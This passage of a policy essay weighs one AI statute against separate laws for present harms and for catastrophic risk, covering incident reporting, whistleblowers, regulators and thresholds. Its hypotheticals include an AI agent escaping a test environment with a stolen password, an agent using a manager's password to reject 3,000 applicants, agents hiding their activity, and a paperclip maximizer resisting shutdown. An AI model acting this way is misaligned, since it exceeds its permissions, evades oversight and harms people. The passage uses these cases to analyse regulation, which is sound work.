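The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its paper on policy proposals endorses three measures that others had proposed for present harms: legal liability, closer scrutiny of how developers build general-purpose models, and human oversight of automated systems. The paper gives brief reasons for the measures and no evidence that they work, but it is evidence that a group worried about extinction saw "considerable overlap" between its own aims and those of researchers who study fairness and accountability.

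Some policies would address both present harms and catastrophic risks, but others would not. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* recommends independent audits, liability for harm, and standards for identifying AI-generated content, all of which could help people whom AI is already harming. It also recommends controls on access to computing power and measures against model leaks, which would not help a job applicant rejected by an AI system.

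Even a shared requirement may demand different things for present harms and catastrophic risks. Human oversight of a loan decision means a reviewer has enough time and authority to reverse the score, while for an AI agent it means an engineer can see what the agent is doing and switch it off. A bank could fully meet the first requirement without knowing how to meet the second. A rule's purpose also affects how strict it should be. The Center for AI Safety hoped that oversight of training data would slow AI research, which it considered dangerously fast, but someone concerned only about bias would have no reason to want a delay once the data were sound.

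Audits for present harms and catastrophic risks also differ. An auditor of a hiring tool compares selection rates, while an auditor of a frontier developer checks whether the developer follows its safety framework. Few people can do both jobs well. But keeping either kind of auditor honest takes much the same rules on who pays them, who can revoke their licence, and what happens if they conceal a bad result.

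Whistleblower protection probably transfers best of all. Suppose an engineer at a hiring software company learns that her employer has hidden a biased test result, and a researcher at a frontier developer learns that his employer has hidden a dangerous one. Both need to be able to tell an official without losing their jobs, and the same legal wording can protect both. The EU AI Act does this with one article that covers reports of any breach. The main difference is that the researcher's evidence might contain instructions for making a weapon, so he needs an official who can receive it securely.

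### One reporting duty, two incidents

Incident reporting is a good test of how much one statute can cover. Suppose a law requires developers and deployers to report any AI system that has caused or nearly caused serious harm, and two incidents happen in the same month.

In the first, a supermarket chain uses software to choose whom to interview. The software selects 60% of the men and 42% of the women, although they are equally qualified, and an analyst in the personnel department notices the gap. In the second, a frontier developer is testing an agent in a closed environment. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the agent uses a stolen password to get out and starts running programs on a university's server.

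Both companies could fill in the same first page, stating who is reporting, which version of the system is involved, how they discovered the problem, who may be affected, whether the harm is continuing, and what they have done about it. The second page would have to differ, with the supermarket giving selection rates for each group and the developer giving the agent's activity logs and a way to detect any copies.

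The deadline is harder to set, because the escape happens at a particular moment, while the discrimination shows only in a pattern of many decisions. After 50 men and 50 women have applied, the software has selected 30 men and 21 women, and even a fair tool would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 14. After 500 of each have applied, it has selected 300 men and 210 women, and a fair tool would produce such a gap far less than once in a million times. Somewhere between those two points, the supermarket has good reason to believe that something is wrong. If the law requires a report too early, the regulator will receive many false alarms, but if it requires certainty first, hundreds more women will lose interviews.

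One rule can still set both deadlines if it depends on urgency. For example, it could require a report within 24 hours when the harm may be spreading and within 15 days otherwise. The clock should start when the company has good reason to believe there is a problem. However, a supermarket that never compares its selection rates will never have such a reason, and a developer may not either, since an AI agent may hide what it does. The law therefore needs to require both companies to monitor for problems as well as report them.

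The supermarket's report should go to an equality or employment regulator, which can check whether other employers use the same software. The developer's report should go to security specialists who are on call at weekends. The law could give companies one address for both and require the officials there to forward each report, though this is useful only if someone competent receives it.

| | Discriminatory hiring tool | Escaped model | What one rule can share |
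|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The employer, which sees the results | The developer | A duty on whoever finds out, and a duty to alert others in the supply chain |
| Trigger | A gap too large to blame on chance | One unauthorised act outside the test | Very little |
| Deadline | Days, once the analysis is done | Hours | A deadline based on whether harm may be spreading |
| Recipient | An equality or employment regulator | Security specialists | One address that forwards reports |
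| Whom to warn | The rejected applicants | The university and anyone else the agent may reach | A duty to warn those affected |
| What to keep secret | Applicants' personal data | The method of escape | A power to redact |

The duty to warn is easy to forget, but it helps individuals the most. A report that only a regulator sees does not help the rejected women. If the supermarket must also tell them, they can bring discrimination claims. A warning would also let the university disconnect its server.

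The EU AI Act comes close to this design. Its single definition of a serious incident covers both deaths and breaches of fundamental rights, but reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports on the most capable models go to the AI Office.

A single place to report incidents is most useful when an incident is relevant to both present harms and catastrophic risks. Suppose an AI agent, told to clear a backlog of job applications, finds a manager's password and uses it to reject 3,000 people without authorization. An equality regulator would want to know who was rejected, and a frontier AI regulator that the agent took a password to finish its task. Under two unconnected laws, the employer might report the rejections but not the use of the password.

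### Premise 3: present harms can accumulate

Kasirzadeh gives another reason a case like the 3,000 rejections could matter. She distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. Her example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists being switched off, because then it would make fewer paperclips. Each gain in resources makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts this growth, so the system keeps acquiring resources until it has used up everything people need to live.

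In the accumulative route, many AI systems each damage one part of society, and damage to one part weakens the others. In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, fabricated evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and attackers can reach power grids through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments struggling with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

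She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months. The example shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage could be permanent, as it would be in an existential catastrophe. Most economies recovered from the pandemic.

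The 2040 scenario has a similar weakness. According to the hypothesis, a modest disturbance could cause a society weakened by many small harms to collapse. But an attack that blacks out three continents isn't modest, and it would count as a catastrophe under any of the statutes and bills that use a casualty figure. So the scenario gives more support to the claim that accumulated harms would worsen a catastrophe than to the claim that they would cause one by themselves.

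Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with agreed thresholds and early warning signs. She doesn't specify the thresholds, and a legislature couldn't write them into a law yet. It would be hard to say how many deepfakes or wrongful refusals bring a society measurably closer to collapse.

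If she is right, rules on hiring, fraud and deepfakes also help prevent catastrophe, so legislators who care only about catastrophe have a reason to fund them. Definitions that require a single incident, as California's does, would leave out one of the two routes to catastrophe. Regulators of different sectors would also need to share what they see, because each would see only a small part of the damage.

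She recommends central control for decisive risk, with international monitoring and emergency powers. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and exchange data, and she would combine the two arrangements in a tiered framework. She compares the network to financial regulators who watch for risks to the whole system. The United States has several financial regulators under separate laws. After the 2008 crisis, Congress kept them and created a council where their heads meet to discuss such risks. Accumulative risk is therefore a strong argument for connecting regulators, but a weaker one for putting all their powers in one act.

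Gaps between laws could still let harm accumulate unseen. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a conceptual working paper without new data, Paz (2025) argues that regulation often pushes harm into areas with less oversight. For example, if a law covers software that "ranks" job applicants, a vendor may market the same software as a tool that "organises" them. A broad statute leaves fewer such areas. But Paz mainly criticises laws that sort systems into fixed risk categories, as the EU's does, and a single statute that relies on such categories can have the same problem.

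### Premise 4: human-rights law already covers catastrophe

If governments must protect people from discrimination because it violates their rights, they may have to protect them from mass death for the same reason. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make this argument under international law in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, is now a general principle of international law. Under this principle, when harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. The right to life obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them, so applying the principle to that right would require states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

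If the argument succeeds, it strengthens the case for one statute, because the loan applicant's protection from discrimination and everyone's protection from a pathogen would both be human rights. An act on AI and human rights would then be incomplete without rules on catastrophic risk. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights came close to this view when it asked for individual remedies and a power to block dangerous models in the same bill.

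Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, and that scientists don't agree on how likely extinction is. They rely partly on the claim that the probability isn't zero. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey measured opinions that few respondents can have had any way to test.

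A non-zero probability is also a very low threshold. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, and similar calculations would justify almost any precaution against many speculative dangers. Precautions can cause deaths too, for instance by delaying a model that would have found a new antibiotic. The principle gives a government a reason to act under uncertainty, but the government needs some minimum standard of evidence to decide which dangers to act on.

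Judges have often required a danger to be imminent. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must protect someone if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. A superintelligence that doesn't exist yet would fail this test, and so might the pathogen model before any customer had decided to use it as a weapon.

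But that test concerns the duty to protect particular people from a criminal. The court has applied a broader duty to dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), it found that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court held that states need laws to license and supervise dangerous activities, whoever the victims turn out to be.

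This case helps with the pathogen model, because the company's own test results could serve as the equivalent of the expert report. A government that had seen them and done nothing would be in much the same position as Turkey. The case helps less with a future loss of control, for which there is no comparable warning about a particular model. The right-to-life argument therefore gets stronger as testing improves, and a duty to test and report would supply some of the necessary evidence.

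It is less clear who could bring the claim. A catastrophe threatens everybody, and courts are reluctant to hear people whose situation is no different from anyone else's. In a 2024 climate case against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights rejected four women's individual claims on similar grounds but accepted one from an association of older women. It ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt an adequate legal framework. A campaign group might try the same approach for AI, but the climate judgment relied on a scientific consensus that doesn't exist for extinction by AI, and the court did not rule on the right to life.

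People who don't exist yet probably can't hold the right either. Bostrom and others consider existential risk so serious in large part because all future generations would be lost. The legal argument doesn't need future generations, since a catastrophe would also kill people alive today. But it wouldn't cover every existential risk. If an AI system took permanent control of human affairs without killing anyone, the argument would have to rely on a right other than the right to life.

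Even a successful claim would be against the state for failing to regulate, not against the developer. A court would ask whether the country's laws were adequate and would have little reason to care whether they were in one act or several.

### Premise 5: people can agree on a text without agreeing on reasons

Advocates who care about discrimination and those who care about extinction have often argued about which matters more. A single statute doesn't require them to settle this. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes how people who disagree about basic values can still agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one because nature has value in itself, another because ecosystems depend on those species, and a third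 because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

Legislators could support a clause protecting whistleblowers in AI companies for different reasons. One might want to expose biased hiring tools, another might want to hear about a model that deceives its developer, and a third might doubt both dangers but dislike companies that punish honest employees. They could all vote for the clause without persuading one another. Those who lose an argument over details also lose less, because passing the law doesn't require rejecting their deeper convictions.

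Sunstein's example of the US Sentencing Commission shows how drafters can get past a deadlock. Its seven members couldn't agree on whether criminal sentences should reflect what offenders deserve or deter other people, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Drafters who disagree about the probability of extinction could likewise borrow a reporting deadline from an existing law on data breaches. But Sunstein warns that agreement doesn't make a rule good, and that the commission may have carried over the ignorance or prejudice of past judges. A deadline designed for stolen customer records might be much too slow for an escaped AI agent.

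Calls for cooperation between people focused on near-term and long-term AI concerns predate the current bills. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, proposed supporting policies that address both. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived separation between the two subjects a mistake. They argued that people concerned about the distant future should pay attention to current policies, which could greatly affect long-term outcomes, and that people concerned about the present could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

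In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to these two groups. They recommended such agreements where people can't resolve the underlying dispute soon and practical action is urgent. One of their examples is a rule against AI-generated disinformation. Someone worried about the next election could support it, and so could someone who thinks a society unable to agree on facts would handle a catastrophe badly.

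Stix and Maas also drew on the history of other technologies. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, a way of combining genes from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas suggest, missed a chance to influence policy. Three cases can't establish that unity among researchers caused the different outcomes, since the technologies and the politics also differed, but they make it plausible.

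Some organisations already take a position that would allow an agreement. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains that the group works on present and near-future problems, takes long-term risks seriously, and objects only when speculation about superintelligence dominates the debate. The paper adds that highly capable models already need urgent governance. AlgorithmWatch could accept a duty to test frontier models without accepting any particular forecast about extinction.

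The danger is that people agree on words without agreeing on what the words require. Sunstein observes that legislators could often create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on terms such as "feasible" or "a margin of safety" and leaving others to decide what they meant. The EU's legislators did something similar with "systemic risk", and within a year of the Act's adoption the drafters of the Code of Practice and several members of the Parliament were arguing about whether the term included discrimination. Stix and Maas consider an agreement on vague principles the worst outcome, because it discourages further debate without producing a usable rule. They recommend tying any agreement to specific, practical policies. A duty to report within 24 hours is specific enough to meet this standard, unlike a duty to develop AI responsibly.

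Stix and Maas admit two further limits. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because its members never worked out where it ends. It is also a stopgap, and a group that settles early on one policy may never have the discussion that would have led it to a better one. A statute makes the second problem worse, since legislators seldom return to a subject soon after passing a large act on it.

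Sunstein was writing mainly about courts, which must decide the case before them and therefore need some way to agree. But a parliament that can't agree can pass nothing, as Canada's did.

### Shared rules or one statute

If all five premises hold, a country should have common rules on reporting, whistleblowers, auditors' independence and liability along the supply chain, its regulators should exchange information, and a majority might vote for all this. Concluding that the rules must be in one act requires a further premise, that common rules work better in one act than across several.

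There is some support for a single statute. If two acts each define a "serious incident", a later amendment may change only one definition, and an incident such as an AI agent taking a manager's password could then meet neither. An employee who wants to report a danger is also more likely to understand her protection if she has to read only one law.

But legislators have other ways to get these benefits. One act can adopt another's definition by referring to it. One regulator can enforce several acts, as Britain's Information Commissioner does with data protection and freedom of information. And legislators can require two regulators under separate acts to pass reports to each other.

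The fifth premise also supports less than a full statute, because it applies to clauses that people favour for different reasons, and a large act also contains clauses that one side doesn't want at all. A legislator who wants our loan applicant to get an explanation may see no need for a compute threshold, and one who fears a pathogen may consider explanations a distraction. They could trade votes, but the trade may collapse when one side thinks it can pass its own clauses alone.

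The premises therefore best support a short common act that contains only the shared rules. It could technically count as a single statute, because injured people could sue under its liability rule and frontier developers would have to report dangerous incidents. But it wouldn't get the applicant's loan reconsidered or let an official stop the pathogen model, because both require rules that the two aims don't share.

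## The case for separate statutes

The argument for separate statutes starts from the rules that the two aims don't share, and has five premises:

1. Rights and risk rules follow different logics, and mixing them weakens the rights.
2. Rules on catastrophic risk bind a handful of developers, while rules on present harms bind many thousands of deployers.
3. The two jobs need regulators with different skills and habits.
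4. A wide bill takes longer to pass and to amend, and gives its opponents more to attack.
5. The two sets of rules go out of date at different speeds.

The conclusion is that a legislature should protect people from present harms in one act and deal with catastrophic risk in another.

### Rights and expected deaths

Risk regulators often rank dangers by expected harm, which is probability times size. Suppose a frontier model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people, for an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. Suppose faulty scoring software also makes banks wrongly refuse credit to 50,000 people a year. A regulator with a single risk scale would have to decide whether the 100 expected deaths or the 50,000 wrongful refusals are worse.

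It would need a common unit, usually money. If it values each death at $10 million, the model's expected harm is $1 billion a year, or $20,000 for each of the 50,000 refusals. The refusals are therefore the greater harm only if they cost their victims more than $20,000 each on average. Buying a car six months late may cost someone far less than that, while losing a house may cost more. The ranking also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the break-even cost falls to $2,000, and the refusals may be the greater harm.

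Our loan applicant, by contrast, has a right against the bank, and her claim is just as strong if she is the only person the software wronged. It doesn't weaken because a worse danger exists elsewhere, and the bank can't defeat it by showing that the software made loans cheaper for a million other customers.

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) examines what happens when lawmakers treat the harms of AI as risks. Risk analysis covers whole populations, so it can lead regulators to dismiss even an immense harm to one person if the collective benefit is large. Like the EU's product-safety approach, it is poorly suited to harms that are hard to count, such as harms to dignity. Regulators who rely on it usually try to make a technology fit for use, and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. Risk regulation also often provides no compensation, so people injured when prevention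 fails may get nothing.

Multiplying probability by size also works poorly for catastrophes. Complex systems have many tiny failures and a few enormous ones, and the record of tiny failures is a poor guide to when an enormous one will come. Kaminski cites a legal scholar's observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify the risk. An AI regulator that took the same view would ignore the person most likely to misuse the pathogen model.

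But Kaminski doesn't conclude that rights and risk rules need separate acts, and one of her examples suggests that they don't. The GDPR requires organisations to assess and reduce the risks of automated decisions, and also gives people a right to contest those decisions, even if the organisation's risk assessment is flawless. When she wrote, the draft EU AI Act contained no individual rights, which she found odd for a law aimed largely at protecting human rights. The final text added a right to an explanation alongside the risk rules.

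An act with two tracks does need a rule for how they interact, because courts generally read a statute as a whole. If the frontier chapter accepts any model whose expected benefits outweigh its risks, as the FRONTIER Act's benchmark does, a bank may argue that the same test applies to its scoring software. The act could prevent this with one sentence providing that no finding about overall benefits is a defence to an individual's claim.

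Two statutes wouldn't avoid the comparison between deaths and refusals either. A government with £50 million to spend would still have to divide it between two regulators, and its finance ministry would probably know less about either danger than an AI regulator would.

### A few developers and thousands of deployers

According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), five to ten American firms develop frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Far more banks, employers, landlords and public bodies use AI to make decisions about people. A duty that costs $2 million a year is trivial for a frontier developer but could ruin a letting agency.

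Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier rules cover companies, or "entities", rather than particular models or uses. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then deal with everything risky the company does, including how it vets its staff, guards its secrets and uses its own models internally.

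They object to using training compute to decide which models a law covers, partly because compute is getting harder to count. A law would have to say whether to include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a training run that failed halfway. If two states gave different answers, one state's law might cover a model that the other's did not. Rules about individual models also miss some dangers. For example, a developer might own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a much weaker model that does, and the combination could be more dangerous than either model alone.

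Their main analogy is with finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with duties that vary by characteristics such as size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. AI systems in wide use are more like the bank's products, since developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them.

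An entity-based law would have applied well to the attack on Hugging Face because its duties would have bound OpenAI as a company, whether the agents were on the market or still in testing. It would also cover a laboratory that spends $20 billion a year and earns nothing, which the FRONTIER Act's size tests exclude.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are much more critical of laws on uses. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It also covered small choices made on the way to the final decision. An employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The example is somewhat strained, and a court might have rejected that reading as absurd, but a small business would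 not want to rely on that.

Their proposal doesn't cover narrow software, such as a program that processes insurance claims, so a law built on their trigger would place no duties on our applicant's bank or its scoring agency. This fits the case for two acts, one for perhaps ten companies and another for everyone who uses software to make decisions about people.

A developer could try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing itself into several companies. American banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, regulators would probably notice the split. A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer.

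Supporters of a single statute can reply that one act can define two groups, as the EU's does, and can question how separate the groups are. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) notes that policymakers increasingly want to regulate AI as a technology as well as in particular applications. The paper assesses risks ranging from harms to vulnerable communities to threats to physical security, and a single general-purpose model could contribute to all of them.

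### One regulator, two regulators or two divisions

A regulator of frontier models would work largely in secret with a few companies it knew well. Its staff would need security clearances and the skill to test a model, and publishing their best evidence might help someone make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear regulation, without endorsing it, as the most intensive example AI regulators could follow. Under it, each plant needs its own operating licence, inspections are continuous, and staff must pass stringent security checks.

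Few people would want a body that hears credit complaints to work like a nuclear inspectorate, because applicants would have little reason to trust it. The complaints body would deal with thousands of strangers, hear both sides, and publish its reasons so that later applicants knew what to expect. A frontier AI regulator that held public hearings, however, might reveal how to make a pathogen.

A legislature could give both jobs to one agency, split them between two agencies, or create one agency with two divisions. Suppose a woman complains about the AI agent that used a manager's password to reject 3,000 job applicants, including her.

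| | One agency | Two agencies | One agency with two divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where she complains | One office | The rights agency, if she knows which it is | One office |
| Who notices the stolen password | The same staff, if they have the technical skill | Perhaps nobody, unless the law requires referrals | The technical division, after an internal referral |
| Secrecy | One set of habits is likely to dominate | Each agency has its own rules | Separate rules, with limits on who sees what |
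| Money | The director can move it between the jobs | The legislature sets two budgets | The legislature can guarantee each division a minimum |

Competition for money within a single agency is easy to underestimate. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the pandemic in the earlier example has only about a 0.3% chance of happening during an official's 30-year career. The frontier staff might do excellent work and never have a disaster to point to, while their colleagues received 50,000 complaints a year. A director who needed visible results would be tempted to move staff to complaints. After a frightening incident, the director could instead face pressure to move staff from complaints to frontier work.

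British regulators told a parliamentary committee that they wanted a coordinating body rather than a "super-regulator", Computer Weekly reported. They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the regulators who know each sector should supervise its use there. The committee later called for a single AI regulator. Four of the regulators have worked together since 2020 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted legal gateways for sharing information, partly to stop technology companies from playing one regulator off against another.

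Regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, which is a reason to discount their preference a little. Their complaint about money is harder to dismiss. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as equivalent to a 35% cut. If Parliament gave the commission new AI duties without more money, the design of the system would make little difference.

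Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. The comparison works better for a frontier model, which experts can test before release, than for scoring software, whose harm depends largely on how a bank uses it.

Finance is a better guide to whether two regulators need two statutes. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that consumer protection laws can complement the rules on institutions. A single act, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, created both a bureau to protect consumers and a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The need for different skills is therefore a good argument for separate bodies or divisions, but it doesn't determine how many acts should create them.

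### Delay and amendment

Supporters of a single statute can answer much of the argument about logics, targets and regulators with careful drafting. The objection about delay is harder for them to answer, because careful drafting also makes the bill longer.

The more goals a bill covers, the more conflicts legislators must settle. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford essay, criticises proposals that claim to address safety, bias, accuracy and privacy together, because many such goals "cannot be jointly satisfied". For example, a bank needs to know its applicants' race to test its software for racial bias, but a privacy rule may discourage it from collecting that information. Legislators can compromise, but each compromise gives someone a new reason to oppose the whole bill.

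*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) argued for passing a narrow law when one was available. New York's RAISE Act was then awaiting the governor's signature, and critics wanted a uniform federal law instead. Salib answered that their complaints, such as vague terms and an underfunded enforcer, applied to almost any law. He expected worse laws or none if legislators rejected bills like this one. He also considered delay unusually harmful because language models had gone from "useless curiosities to elite computer programmers" in four years.

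He was right that narrow bills could pass, as California, New York and Illinois have shown. But a narrow law can also require too little. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That criticism is fair, at least for the American laws.

Salib praised RAISE and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, for ruling out lawsuits by private parties. This made the bills easier for developers to accept, but it would be a serious defect in a law on present harms, because our loan applicant needs to be able to sue. If one bill contained both sets of rules, companies that feared her lawsuit would have a reason to fight the frontier rules too, and the sponsors might drop her right to sue in order to save the rest.

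Combining the rules can lose or gain votes, depending on what legislators care about most. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 35 want only the rights, 35 want only the frontier rules, 20 want both, and 10 want neither. As separate bills, each passes with 55 votes. If members vote against any bill that contains a part they dislike, the combined bill gets 20. Now suppose that 35 want only the rights, 25 want only the frontier rules, and 40 want neither. Both separate bills fail, but a combined bill could pass with 60 votes if each group accepted the other's part to get its own.

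The scarcity of legislation can also be an argument for either a narrow bill or a broad one. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Sponsors might keep a bill short to improve its chances, or include everything they want because Congress may not return to the subject for a decade. Canada's bill, which stalled in a dispute over a privacy tribunal, shows the risk of including everything. But supporters of a narrow frontier law should also expect to lose allies once it passes, since legislators who mainly wanted the safety rules will have less to bargain for.

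The difficulty of amending a broad act is a weaker argument for separate statutes. Changing one threshold risks reopening every other dispute in the act, but about two years after adopting its AI Act, the EU changed the dates for its hiring and credit rules without changing the timetable for frontier models. A legislature with a stable majority can probably keep an amendment this narrow more easily than a divided Congress can.

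### Rules that go out of date

An American credit law from 1970 still gives our applicant her best claim in California, because what counts as wrong data about a person has changed little since then. Definitions of a frontier model have become outdated much faster. Caputo explains that for several years, regulators could roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources used to train it.

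In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to compute them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered the smaller version, o1-mini, although it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The bill would also have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model.

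Courts can often keep a broadly worded right up to date by interpreting it. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court applied a rule about automated "decisions" to a credit score without any amendment to the text. But a court could not lower a training compute threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^24 through interpretation.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly. They accept that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and would limit this power and have elected politicians oversee it. Delegation can also leave officials unable to change important parts of a law. The EU let officials update much of its AI act, but not its focus on models rather than companies. Because the act regulates models, it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies one has made a new model with its own duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect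 a threshold based on a company's spending to need fewer changes, because the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

None of this requires two acts. One act could order a review of its compute threshold every year and of its rights every five years. It could also make an experimental power over models expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An expiry date would be dangerous for our applicant's right, because a slow legislature could let the right lapse by accident.

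The two parts of an AI law may also need different delegated powers. Officials may need to raise or lower a compute threshold, but a power to shorten the list of protected decisions could let them remove credit scoring from the law without a vote. The EU's act limits that danger by letting the Commission take a use off the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the change doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Drafters have reason to write separate updating clauses because the two parts age differently, but they can put both clauses in a single act if they make clear which part each one covers.

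### Resilience before special powers

Advocates of one statute and of two both tend to assume that a law on catastrophic risk should give officials special powers over developers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that restricting powerful models to a few developers would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on those few, so a single failure would do more damage.

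Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritize resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether an advertiser or a fraudster will send the email, but an email filter can check it for signs of fraud. For the pathogen, similar defences would include having DNA suppliers check their orders and hospitals detect outbreaks early.

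Unlike an order to halt a model, this approach still works after thousands of people have copied the model, and it also helps against a pathogen that someone made without AI. It supports the case for separate statutes too, since a law on DNA orders or hospital networks doesn't need to define AI. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is an example.

Resilience may come too late, because a country may need ten years to secure its hospitals and a dangerous model could arrive in two. Ball and Ramakrishnan would support massive spending on resilience if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they expect the best defences to use frontier models, which somebody would still have to regulate. "Resilience" can also include some of the powers that Narayanan and Kapoor would postpone. Kaminski, for example, counts compulsory kill switches and preset thresholds for shutting a system down as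 resilience tools.

Winter and Bullock in effect answer this view. They see a real possibility that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years, and they think it is very uncertain what that AI will be able to do. They also think that a government needs years to become a competent regulator, so it can't wait for clear evidence of danger. Their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy rules for now while preparing officials to act well later. It includes reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at laboratories and, most importantly, expert staff. They describe the burden as small. An abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

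The two approaches agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. The main disagreement is about how much warning society will get. If dangerous capabilities spread over decades, governments can strengthen hospitals and networks first and add powers when they see a need. If the warning lasts only months, governments will need trained staff and a working relationship with developers before it begins.

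Events in 2026 give some support to Winter and Bullock on this point. Members of Congress introduced a bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, but by early December Congress had passed none of its frontier AI proposals. The attention that a warning draws can fade before Congress passes a law in response.

Their argument about money is much weaker. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. Supporters of almost any programme could claim a 5% chance, including supporters of programmes that work against each other.

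Their strategy also leaves officials without the legal power to act on dangers they discover. If the company with the pathogen model reported its test results, expert officials could confirm the danger, but they could only ask the company to stop. Winter and Bullock suggest a device that might help, a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. A legislature could pass an emergency power in that form now, but it would have to agree on the condition in advance, which is the hardest part of writing the bills before Congress.

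Legislators could achieve most of what Winter and Bullock want with a short act and a larger budget, without settling anything about loans or hiring. These measures would do almost nothing directly for our applicant. But Winter and Bullock also urge Congress not to displace state laws before it has decided on a federal approach to the same problem, which might protect her indirectly.

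## Whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

A legislature that passes a short act on frontier models may have less time and money for people like our loan applicant. Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe hurts her even if no act passes, because it draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. If they are right, she has a reason to want legislators either to cover both subjects in one act, so that they can't take up one and forget the other, or to drop the subject of catastrophe altogether.

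### The claim and its three versions

The claim is that worry about catastrophe causes present harms to get less public concern, less action from legislators, or less money and skilled staff than they otherwise would. Any one of these effects can occur without the others. For example, voters might care about biased lending as much as ever while their parliament spends the year on pathogen risks.

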